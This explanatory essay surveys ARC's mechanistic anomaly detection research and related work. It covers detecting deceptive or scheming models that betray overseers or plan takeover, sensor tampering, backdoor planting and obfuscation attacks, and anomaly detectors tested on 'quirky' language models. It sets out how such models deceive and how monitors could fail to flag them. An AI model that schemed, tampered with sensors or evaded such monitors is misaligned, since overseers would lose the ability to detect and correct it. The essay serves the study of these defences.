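Christiano also hopes to use MAD against deceptive alignment. He imagines a model that learns to predict videos but wants as many paperclips as possible. During training, it decides that it has to predict accurately to survive. Its predictions vary from one video to the next because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. Once people are using the model, it gives false predictions, which vary with what would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the network, but MAD is meant to detect that the predictions now vary for a different reason.

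A commenter, Vikrant Varma, objected that the model's deceptive reasoning also affects its output during training, so the normal explanation would include it. Christiano replied that such a model in effect decides each time whether to tell the truth or betray its operators. On the trusted data it always tells the truth, so a sub-explanation can replace this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and explain that data equally well. When the model lies, this sub-explanation can't account for the output, so the algorithm flags the output.

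Xu gave a similar answer about a model that plans to take over on day 50 and checks the date every day. If training stops at day 40, part of the explanation for its good behaviour is that the check always finds a date before day 50. That is no longer true on day 50, so the detector can raise a flag without identifying what the model is about to do. But it might also flag a harmless model the first time it processes a date in 2024, because its training data ended earlier. Filan doubted that the day-50 betrayal involved a new mechanism, since the model had been following the same plan from the start.

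After a flag, the operators could shut the model down and retrain it on the input that led to the betrayal. This lets them correct the model even if it behaved perfectly throughout training. It only helps if the flag comes before the harm is done, for instance when the model has settled on a harmful plan but not yet carried it out. Christiano also warns that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some situations, such as when people depend on a vital system. In others, people might not be able to tell what the right output was even after the flag, and so couldn't retrain the model properly. Both kinds of situation would need another safeguard.

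Xu sees sensor tampering and deceptive alignment as closely related, because in both cases the model starts choosing its actions by a different mechanism than it used in training. In 2023 he thought the most likely outcome was that the approach wouldn't work at all, but that if it did, it would probably solve both problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account that ARC published in 2026, also describes a working version of MAD as a cure for deceptive alignment, and for reward hacking, where a model gets good scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. But it adds that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put MAD aside while it studies why models achieve low loss.

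## When the unusual reason is good and the usual reason is bad

MAD treats a new reason for a good-looking result as a warning and a familiar reason as reassurance. Either can be a mistake. An AI might have to protect the diamond in a way nobody has tried before, and the detector would then flag an action the owner wants. Or a model might have behaved well all along because it was waiting for a chance to take power. If it later betrays its overseers, it may be acting for the same reason as before, and the detector might miss the betrayal.

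### A defence that nobody has seen before

Suppose the diamond always appeared safe in the trusted data because nobody tried to steal it. Then a thief arrives and the AI stops him with a clever defence. The absence of thieves explains all of the trusted behaviour, so it counts as a plausibly good set of reasons by itself, but it can't explain why the diamond is still there now. The defence therefore gets a score of zero, just as faked sensors would. In an appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post, Christiano warns that the detector may "work too well" in this sense.

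He considers this problem much more severe than the false alarms caused by many small reasons. More trusted data or a smaller ε can reduce those false alarms, but neither helps with this problem if the data never contain a robbery.

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vaniver argued that the most important tasks typically require success for an unusual reason. A cancer that nobody can yet treat has no earlier cures to compare a new drug with, so no drug could cure it for the normal reason. Vaniver added that there might still be a normal reason why a patient looks healthy. Christiano agreed that this was the reason to check. The patient should look healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may be healthy for a new one. Xu made the same distinction when Filan asked what would happen if the AI could save the diamond only by beating the devil at chess. Xu wants the diamond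 to appear on camera for the normal reason, but to be there for any reason.

Christiano has three replies to the problem. The one he considers least important is that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, because it could carry out plans that no human understands as long as the diamond appears on camera through the same mechanism as before. He gives more weight to the second, that some uses of MAD can tolerate these alarms. Against deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to check. This doesn't help with ELK, which is meant for plans that people can't judge by looking. Xu told Filan that a detector limited to familiar situations might deal with at least some deceptive alignment, but he didn't expect the form of ELK it would give to be very useful. The reply Christiano considers most important is that the problem has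 plausible fixes.

### Two sensors and three causal paths

Christiano doesn't think a fix is possible with only one sensor. The camera's picture comes at the end of a chain of causes that starts with the absence of a thief, and "the normal reason" refers to the whole chain. Nothing singles out the one link the owner cares about, that the diamond is safe.

He therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate both respond to the diamond, so their causal histories meet at "the diamond is safe". In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half of the training cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one in a quarter of cases, but they do so in half because both are responding to the same diamond.

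The repaired algorithm looks for the normal reason for this agreement:

1. Take every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted data where both sensors look good.

2. For a new input, keep only the sub-explanations that account for the camera's reading and for the plate's reading, each taken separately.

3. Among those, find the one that accounts for the least of their agreement. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, flag the input.

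There are three paths by which both sensors can show a diamond:

| Path | What explains each reading separately | Can a sub-explanation leave out the agreement? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | With no thief, the diamond is safe, and a safe diamond makes each sensor look good | No | Passes |
| Theft prevented | The defence keeps the diamond safe, and a safe diamond makes each sensor look good | No | Passes |
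| Sensors faked | Tampering makes the camera look good, and tampering makes the plate look good | Yes | Flagged |

The second step saves the clever defence by making the algorithm keep the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. The algorithm could otherwise drop that link, and would then have no explanation for either reading. The sub-explanation must also contain the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because it can't explain the trusted data without it. Together, these links explain the agreement on the new input. The sub-explanation can still leave out joint tampering, which is rare in the trusted data.

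Xu gave Filan an example with five levers, each costing a dollar to flip. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the thief. The fourth and fifth each fake one of the two sensors. A search for the cheapest plan finds the two-dollar fake before the three-dollar wall. The original algorithm would flag both plans because the AI has never built a wall or faked a sensor before, but the repaired one should flag only the fake.

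Xu admits that it sounds absurd to explain why each sensor looks good without explaining why both do, since the second fact follows from the first. But the repair needs explanations of this kind, which treat the sensors' agreement as a separate quantity and don't have to include everything that follows logically from them. Christiano thinks this is plausible for cumulant propagation, a method that carries averages, variances and correlations through a calculation step by step.

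Filan objected that a capable AI's goal of making the diamond look safe would be a common cause of both sensor readings and would therefore explain why they agree. Xu replied that an explanation has to include how the AI's action affected each sensor, and at that level there are two separate manipulations. He also said he found this area confusing.

A good fake diamond creates a similar difficulty. It fools both the camera and the plate, so the two causal histories meet at "something that looks and weighs like a diamond is on the plate". If the explanation treats that as the common cause, rather than "the diamond is safe", the fake will pass. Sensors that the fake can't fool would help, and Christiano expects the real world to offer far more relationships to work with than his example does.

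A detector built on sensors might also make those sensors harder to improve. Filan asked what would happen if the AI made the human observers healthier and more alert, which would change how their reports agree. Xu assumes that people would design such upgrades themselves. If the owner added a sixth camera to five trusted ones, the detector would ignore it until the owner supplied new trusted data covering all six, using the first five to check the new one. Replacing all the cameras at once would be dangerous, because nobody could check whether the new ones were right.

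Christiano had mostly put the repair aside by the time he published it, because its details depend on what an explanation turns out to be. He told Vaniver that he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this strategy. He also doubted that anyone could say much about unfamiliar situations before solving the simpler case.

### Half-finished tampering

ARC later considered another way to tell a new defence from tampering. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes it in a series of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He was very sceptical of ARC's plans when he left, and he warns that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu saw those plans.

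Matolcsi illustrates the problem with a robber who builds a swarm of nanobots to snatch the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any definition would count this as the usual reason and still count sensor tampering as unusual. His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on trusted examples would probably flag such events by mistake. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different kind of drill, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He adds that without a working algorithm, this disagreement may not be meaningful.

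The later proposal relies on what happens when someone carries out only part of a plan. Half of an honest defence may fail to save the diamond, but the cameras will still agree about whether it is there. Half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. The detector would therefore ask the predictor what the cameras would show if the AI took only some of its planned actions, and flag the plan if any selection made the cameras disagree. With a thief at the door and two actions in each plan, the results might be:

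| Actions left in the plan | Honest plan: lock the door and bar the window | Tampering plan: fake camera 1 and fake camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Both cameras show the diamond | Both cameras show the diamond |
| Only one | Both cameras show an empty pedestal | One camera shows the diamond and the other an empty pedestal |
| Neither | Both cameras show an empty pedestal | Both cameras show an empty pedestal |

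The test doesn't depend on whether the defence is familiar, so the nanobots should pass it. Half as many nanobots might fail to protect the diamond, but that wouldn't make the cameras contradict each other.

Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but has several objections, including that it has little to do with the rest of ARC's research. If the plan were written in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and see how the forecast changed. If humans can't read the plan, they could still delete parts at random or add noise to the model's activations. Matolcsi considers such experiments promising, but he doesn't see why they need a theory of explanation, and he knows of no concrete proposal for using one.

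The number of selections also grows exponentially. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ selections, so a plan with 30 actions has more than a billion. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this, because an efficient search could probably find the revealing selections without trying them all.

Matolcsi sees a further problem if the AI hires people to fake the cameras or builds another AI to do it. If the detector deletes half of the AI's actions, the helpers will probably either fake every camera or never start. The cameras agree in both cases, so the tampering goes unnoticed. As he understands it, ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the helpers will fake camera 1" and "the helpers will fake camera 2", and deleting one of them should make the picture inconsistent.

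This works only if the explanation covers what the helpers do to each camera, not just their wish to do the job. Matolcsi also can't tell how such a deletion would affect an honest plan. For example, any defence works partly because gravity is constant, and he doesn't know whether the forecast would stay coherent without that fact. He says he may have misunderstood this version of the proposal.

In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher conceded part of the point about helpers. If an AI builds another AI to do the job, neither the first AI nor its owner can be sure that the new one is aligned. The researcher said ARC aims to align AI systems in the current paradigm and doesn't promise that those systems will succeed in aligning the ones they build. The comment doesn't settle how the deletion test would deal with hired helpers.

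In the last case, the thief tampers with the cameras. Suppose the AI locks the vault and shields two cameras from him. If the detector deletes the lock and one of the shields, the thief takes the diamond and fakes the unshielded camera's feed, while the other camera shows an empty pedestal. Because the two feeds don't match, the detector flags an AI that was honestly protecting both the diamond and the cameras. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet. He considers it fairly serious, though less so than the fact that nobody knows how to implement the proposal.

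Another ARC researcher, giving a personal view in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, listed false alarms in MAD among the three objections that worried them most. The researcher added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve all three.

### A betrayal for the usual reason

False alarms are a problem when a good action has a new reason. Matolcsi's argument about scheming models concerns the opposite case, a terrible action with an old reason:

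1. A scheming model always takes the action that it expects to bring it the most power in the long run.

2. During training, that action is to behave well, so the pursuit of power explains its good behaviour on the trusted data.

3. When the model gets a real chance to take over, the pursuit of power leads it to betray its overseers.

4. MAD flags an output only if it arises for a different reason than on the trusted data.

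5. So MAD doesn't flag the betrayal.

ARC can accept the description of the model in the first three steps. Its reply to the fourth, as in Christiano's answer to Vikrant Varma, is that the detector compares the mechanisms that make outputs vary. A sub-explanation that assumes the model always decides to tell the truth fits the trusted data but not the betrayal.

An explanation that mentions the pursuit of power does cover both, but that alone doesn't let the betrayal pass, because the algorithm uses the plausibly good sub-explanation that explains the new output worst. When Ramana Kumar worried that one explanation might fit both trusted and dangerous cases, Christiano replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post that such explanations do no harm as long as others fit only the trusted data.

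This seems a good answer to the argument as stated, but it works by treating anything that was constant in training as suspicious once it changes. The absence of thieves was constant too, so the reasoning that flags the schemer also flags the clever defence, at least without one of the repairs. Matolcsi sees the same dilemma. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" causes false alarms in unfamiliar situations, while a broad one includes the schemer's pursuit of power. He doesn't rule out a definition that avoids both problems, but he never understood why ARC believes one must exist.

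Filan reached a similar conclusion by considering a person learning chess for the first time. At a very general level, the person reasons about chess as they would about any other game. But a description general enough to cover a new game might also cover a model that is always waiting until it can take over. Xu called this "an extremely valid objection".

For deceptive alignment, ARC can choose the narrow definition and accept the alarms, provided the people who examine them can recognise a harmful plan.

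The narrow definition also assumes that the model was honest throughout the trusted data. Matolcsi points out that a deceptive model might already have committed small, invisible acts of subversion there. Suppose it did so in 1 per cent of trusted cases, these acts affected the behaviour in question, and the owner has set ε at 0.1 per cent. A sub-explanation that fixes the decision at "tell the truth" would then miss 1 per cent of the behaviour, so it would no longer count as plausibly good. The algorithm would have to keep the decision in the explanation, and the betrayal could go unflagged. Raising ε above 1 per cent would solve this but cause more false alarms. Matolcsi thinks it is probably impossible to collect data diverse enough to be useful and free of such behaviour.

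Xu has a tentative idea for checking the trusted data. A network with random weights can't carry out a coherent plan to fake the sensors, so when the diamond appears on camera after its actions, the diamond is really there. Researchers could then ask whether the diamond appears on camera for the same reason when a more capable version of the model chooses the actions. Xu told Filan that the question was complicated and that he didn't fully understand it.

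A model can fail in this way without a hidden goal. The Alignment Research Center's post describes a predictor that honestly tries to forecast what it will see but suspects that it is in a simulation built by someone who wants to influence predictors like it. It forecasts ordinary events correctly until some crucial moment, when it concludes that the simulators are likely to step in and makes a false forecast. One could say that it has been predicting its own observations all along, just as one could say that the schemer has been pursuing power all along. Christiano expects MAD to catch both for the same reason, since the predictor's belief about the simulators starts to affect its output only at that moment.

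Kumar raised a case in which no belief or decision changes. A predictor may contain circuits that act like object permanence on the trusted data but don't represent objects staying in place. On a new input, these circuits might predict that the diamond is safe when it is gone. Christiano said this didn't look possible to him and asked for a concrete example, including what would make the diamond look safe. He was less worried about the model simply predicting the wrong footage, because developers could train it on the correct footage.

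Charlie Steiner questioned the step from checking why the diamond looks safe to checking why an AI makes its decisions, because an owner who needs a second AI to judge whether the first is reasoning normally may need a third to judge the second. Christiano replied in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post that there isn't supposed to be a second AI. The detector's searches for an explanation and a sub-explanation are problems in NP, which means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly even if finding one is hard. An untrustworthy system could therefore help with the search without anyone having to trust its judgement. But this requires a formal definition of explanation to check the answer against.

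In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a use of explanations that doesn't require anyone to decide which reasons are normal. If researchers know mechanistically why a model's predictions are accurate in training, they can predict when that accuracy will decline, for example because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Such an explanation could reveal a schemer before it acts. It wouldn't be enough to reveal sensor tampering, because a forecast of faked footage can be accurate.

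Christiano still believes explanations could help researchers define training objectives by the causes of what they observe, but he says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan.

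## Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Even with a perfect definition of "the normal reason", MAD would need a detector that can work out which reason produced a given output without taking much longer than the model itself. ARC's plan therefore assumes that if an output can arise in two clearly different ways, some efficient test can tell which one produced it. Christiano examines this assumption in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from December 2022. He calls it ARC's "plan A", but gives only about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of it is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

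### A number that passes for prime

Christiano's hardest example is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a random smaller number a, raise it to the power n and divide by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes:

aⁿ ≡ a (mod n)

The test is fast even for huge numbers, and every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for the first or second a tried. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a. The textbook section *Primes — Probably* uses it to introduce Carmichael numbers, the non-primes with this property.

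A number passes for every a if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime such as 563 meets this condition trivially, because its only prime factor is 563 and 562 divides 562. For 561, n − 1 is 560, and the condition holds three times over:

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

If 17 doesn't divide a, then a¹⁶ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 17. So does a⁵⁶⁰, which is (a¹⁶)³⁵, and a⁵⁶¹ therefore leaves the same remainder as a. If 17 does divide a, both remainders are zero. The same argument works for 3 and 11, so a⁵⁶¹ and a also leave the same remainder when divided by 561. This means 561 passes because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16, while 563 passes because it is prime.

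Suppose someone asks an AI for a large prime with some further property and accepts any number that passes Fermat's test. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may return a Carmichael number. Similarly, a search for actions predicted to produce good footage may return one that tampers with the sensors.

The analogy describes a stranger failure than the vault example does. Fermat's test never calculates the factors of n, so it has no record of why n passed. A predictor that worked this way wouldn't know whether the sensor readings were accurate, so it couldn't tell us even if it were honest. Christiano thinks the result could still be a competent AI that disempowers humanity. One could argue that this isn't a failure of alignment, but he thinks "knowledge" is too vague a concept to settle the matter.

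The Miller-Rabin test can tell primes from Carmichael numbers because it also checks square roots of 1. If n is prime, the only numbers whose squares leave remainder 1 when divided by n are those that leave 1 or −1 themselves. With n = 561 and a = 2, the power 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1, but its square root 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67 rather than 1 or −1, so 561 isn't prime. According to *Primality Tests*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, any composite number has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing one round. Ten rounds bring that below one in a million.

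The example therefore doesn't refute the premise, and Christiano knew of no other function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. He didn't consider this strong evidence for the premise, which is a claim about every possible circuit and has consequences for fields as different as number theory and neural networks. It is also hard to search for a counterexample without a precise definition of "distinct mechanisms".

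Christiano also worried that a good test might exist but be hard to find. Gradient descent could learn Fermat's test without ever finding Miller-Rabin, which is more complex. People also knew Fermat's test for many years before they found Miller-Rabin in the 1970s. A general method for upgrading Fermat's test would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. Christiano hoped for a short instruction, such as "randomise these parts of the test", that would take fewer parameters to specify than Fermat's test itself. He didn't have one, but said that finding one would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the premise.

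If the premise is false, MAD is not the only approach in trouble. Rewarding honest answers doesn't help if gradient descent can't learn to recognise tampering, and neither does interpretability if no efficient test exists. Christiano lists three fallbacks:

1. Make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task.

2. Make them robust enough that tampering succeeds only if the AI is trying to tamper, and detect the attempt.

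3. Find a way to check that the AI "knows what's going on", and rely on methods that work whenever it does.

The first fallback would mean depending on the arms race with the vault's own security system that he had hoped to avoid.

### The backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoor defense, a related problem that can be defined exactly. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the original model to an aligned one, the backdoored model to a deceptive one, and the trigger to a sign that training is over. ARC's overview of its research treats backdoor defense as a stand-in for the general task of distinguishing mechanisms.

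Earlier work by Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model will reveal. The 2024 paper therefore gives the defender an easier job, which is to judge one particular input when the model receives it. The game uses a class F of functions that take n bits and return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.

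2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.

3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw further examples from D, and must accept or reject.

The defender should accept f and reject f*, and wins automatically if f* breaks the rule in step 3. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

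The random trigger makes defence possible. If attackers could choose x*, they could take two functions that differ at a single input, call either one the original, and use that input as the trigger. They must also choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor at x* and "insert" a backdoor by removing it. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) compares this game with a rival definition in which the distribution is fixed and the attacker chooses the inputs. ARC's attacker can choose the distribution but not the trigger, so neither definition is stricter overall.

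### Defence with unlimited computing power

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. Christiano and colleagues prove that, as d grows, the best achievable confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for dε up to a constant factor. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/d.

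The proof gives a defence that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attack that limits every defence to at most 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these figures are above one half. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best defence wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time.

The defender uses the function, without needing to understand it, to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, or 200,000 in this example, and learns a new function from those labels. Since f and f* rarely differ, the sample has at most a 1 in 5 chance of including an input where they do, so the new function usually resembles the original. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new functions' outputs on the suspicious input, and rejects that input if the majority disagrees with the function they were given. The attack changes the function only at the trigger, which belongs to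 a set of inputs where the values at the others give no information about what the value at the trigger should be.

ARC thinks a deceptive model would probably meet the condition on ε, because training would remove deception that appeared more often. But ARC doesn't expect this defence to work against real deception. A deceptive model would reason carefully about when to deceive rather than choose at random, and a new model trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The paper also analyses a defence that samples a function similar to the given one instead of learning a new one. This defence has almost the same guarantee and might need less computation, but ARC warns that the "normal" functions such methods favour could themselves be deceptive.

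### Defence in a reasonable time

The exact version of the voting defence takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, any δ > 0 and any ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), a method that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ wins with confidence 1 − δ. They compare this with efficient PAC learnability, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, with high probability and as few errors as one likes. They prove four results:

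| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable |
| Programs can consult a random function (a "random oracle") | With probability 1 − O(2^(−n^c)) for all c, there is a class of quickly computable functions that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable |
| One-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable |
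| Inputs are uniformly random | Decision trees of polynomial size are efficiently defendable, without drawing any examples, in about the time it takes to evaluate one tree |

The first result uses the voting defence with an efficient learning algorithm. The second uses a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. No algorithm can learn them efficiently, but the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, so the defender can always accept. The paper conjectures that an example without the random oracle exists if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

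The third result matters most for ARC, because circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with the same behaviour it came from. The attack also needs a pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key K to produce outputs that look random. The key must be "puncturable" at x*, meaning that a modified key still gives the right output everywhere else but leaves the output at x* looking random. The attack has three steps:

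1. Let f be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with key K.

2. Build a second circuit that uses the punctured key everywhere except x*, where it has the correct output written in. It behaves exactly like f, so once obfuscated it can't be told apart from f.

3. Flip the written-in output to get f*. Someone who has only the punctured key can't tell the wrong output from the right one.

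A polynomial-time defender therefore does at best negligibly better than a coin toss at distinguishing f with a random input from f* with its trigger, although f* is wrong on only one input in 2ⁿ.

This doesn't refute Christiano's premise as he first stated it. An efficient test for the backdoor exists, which is to check whether the input is x*. But no efficient defender can find that test by studying the finished circuit, so its existence doesn't help the owner of the vault. Christiano's worry about learning Fermat's test but not Miller-Rabin was also about finding a test.

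The result on decision trees is more encouraging, because the defence looks at how the function reaches its output. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf with an answer. Suppose the trigger's path checks i different bits in f and j in f*. The inputs that reach the same two leaves make up at least 2^−(i + j) of all inputs. The two trees disagree on all of them, so this share can't exceed ε, and at least one of the paths must be long. A random input rarely takes a very long path through f, because f has a limited number of leaves, so a long path is a sign of a backdoor. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and 99 per cent confidence, the defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more different bits. This works if ε is below one in ten billion.

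Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and they come much closer to MAD than voting does. But a similar idea fails for Boolean formulas, which combine bits with "and" and "or". One might flag an input if some gate in the formula receives a combination of values that is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoor that escapes this check. With four bits, the original formula is x₃x₄, meaning that both bits must be 1. The backdoored formula is

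((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where ∨ means "or". It simplifies to x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₃x₄, which differs from the original only on the input 1110. Read's construction works for any number of bits, and every gate still receives each combination of values at least one time in eight. With many bits, the trigger is extremely rare, yet no single gate does anything unusual. The unusual event appears only after someone rewrites the formula so that one part of it computes x₁x₂x₃. A detector may therefore have to find a better description of the computation before it can see that anything is abnormal. Whether some efficient defence works for all short formulas is still an open question.

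### Watching the training

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the obfuscated circuit. ARC still takes the result seriously, because researchers already understand little of how trained networks work. ARC responds that developers have more information than the defender in the game, since they can observe all of training. A defender who had the original key K could run the pseudorandom function on the suspicious input, compare the outputs and find the backdoor immediately. In 2024 ARC proposed studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation.

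Michael Winer makes this a central part of the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. He accepts that reading the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, because a model could be adversarially obfuscated. He proposes that researchers instead record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, and pass it to an estimator of the model's behaviour. If a harmful plan depended on a chemical fact unknown to humans, the estimator would have received that fact when the model learned it. Winer says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is known to be honest.

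This answers the obfuscation theorem only if researchers can recognise the structure as it appears. They can see every update to the weights, but the updates are long lists of numbers that don't directly give them the key. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate. He would regard continued failure on simple examples as "a huge red flag".

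Some independent work supports the idea that how a backdoor gets into a model matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can't write the function and can influence it only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, then the training procedure is itself a way to learn the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure to recover it. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way.

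Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 per cent, after each side was given 10,000 trigger examples. When the rule depended on a secret random weight for every position, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance.

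The proof requires labelled examples of the trigger. Developers facing a deceptive model may have none, and no one taught the model to betray them by labelling examples. Kaneko's result therefore removes the obfuscation problem for one common kind of attack, but it doesn't establish that watching training would expose deception.

### Checking a fast model against a slow one

ARC has also studied an easier problem called safe distillation, which avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. It assumes a trusted model T that gives the right answers but is very slow, perhaps because it uses long chains of thought. Developers train a faster and smarter model U to do the same tasks, but worry that U may be a schemer. The detector must flag any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give, and must take no longer than U does, so it can't run T.

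Matolcsi says that when he was at ARC, his colleagues thought they would definitely have to solve this problem on the way to MAD. It isn't obviously impossible, because U can solve the same tasks as T, so the information needed to predict T's answer may already be somewhere inside U. The vague plan was to find parts of the two models that play the same role and use them to locate that information.

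Matolcsi's counterexample is chess. Let U be a strong chess network, and let T be an exhaustive search that follows every line of play to the end of the game. T's choice of move is well defined, but finding it takes exponential time. The detector has to explain why U and T often choose the same move, and detect when U deliberately plays a bad one. Matolcsi can't imagine matching U's activations to parts of the search. U may evaluate a position using patterns learned from experience, and nothing in an exhaustive search corresponds to those patterns.

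This objection to matching the two models doesn't prove that no fast detector exists. U might contain its own estimate of the best move, and a detector that could read this estimate would detect when U didn't act on it. But nothing in the search procedure indicates where in the network to look. Matolcsi expects the same difficulty in more realistic cases, such as when U answers in a single pass through the network while T reasons at length, searches the internet or consults people. He concludes that a slow trusted model clarifies the question but does little to help answer it, so researchers would still have to solve the general problem of detecting anomalies from examples.

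## What anomaly detectors have achieved on language models

MAD as ARC describes it needs a formal definition of explanation, which nobody has yet. Researchers outside ARC have tested simpler detectors on language models. Most record statistics of a model's activations on trusted inputs, then flag new inputs where those statistics look different. Checking the flags requires knowing which outputs arise abnormally, so researchers usually train the abnormal behaviour into the model themselves.

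### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has run several of these experiments. The first, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023), took eight language models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and trained each one further on 12 sets of two-choice questions, separately for each set, to produce 96 "quirky" models. These models answer as correctly as they can if the prompt contains the name Alice, but follow a faulty rule if it contains Bob. In addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right answer, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. For questions about whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, Bob's rule is to check whether it lies east of Greenwich, which gives the right answer for Tokyo and the wrong one for New York. The model gives the same answer about Tokyo for Alice and Bob but reaches it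 in different ways, which is the situation MAD targets.

Mallen and Belrose fitted their detector without any examples of Bob's behaviour:

1. Take the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, as trusted data.

2. At each layer of the model, train a probe to predict from the activations whether Alice would answer "true" or "false".

3. For each trusted question, put the outputs of all the probes into one list of numbers, x. Fit a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve in many dimensions, to these lists. It has a mean μ and a covariance Σ, which describes how the numbers vary together.

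4. Score a new question by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)). A deviation counts for more if it is in a direction where the trusted data hardly vary.

They then tested the detector on the hardest quarter of the questions. It had to give high scores to Bob's hard questions but not to Alice's, although it had no hard questions of either kind to learn from.

The measure of success was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a random question with Bob gets a higher anomaly score than a random question with Alice. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best type of probe averaged 0.94 over 11 tasks. Its AUROC rounded to 1.00 on all five arithmetic tasks but was only 0.78 on science questions.

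The share of anomalies a detector catches depends on how many false alarms its users will accept, so an AUROC of 0.94 doesn't mean that it catches 94 per cent of them. If the scores for Alice and Bob follow two bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUROC that wrongly flags 1 per cent of Alice's answers would catch only about 45 per cent of Bob's.

Mallen and Belrose also tried the more ambitious task of reading the correct answer from the activations when Bob was in the prompt. Their best probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, separated true statements from false ones on Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.72. The model's own answers scored 0.59 on the same questions, and 0.80 on hard questions with Alice in the prompt. The probe therefore recovered a good part of the latent knowledge missing from the model's answers. This is encouraging for ELK, but the models had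 learned the right answers from correct labels in Alice's prompts, even on hard questions, and nobody could supply such labels for the questions that matter most to ELK.

### A harder version of the test

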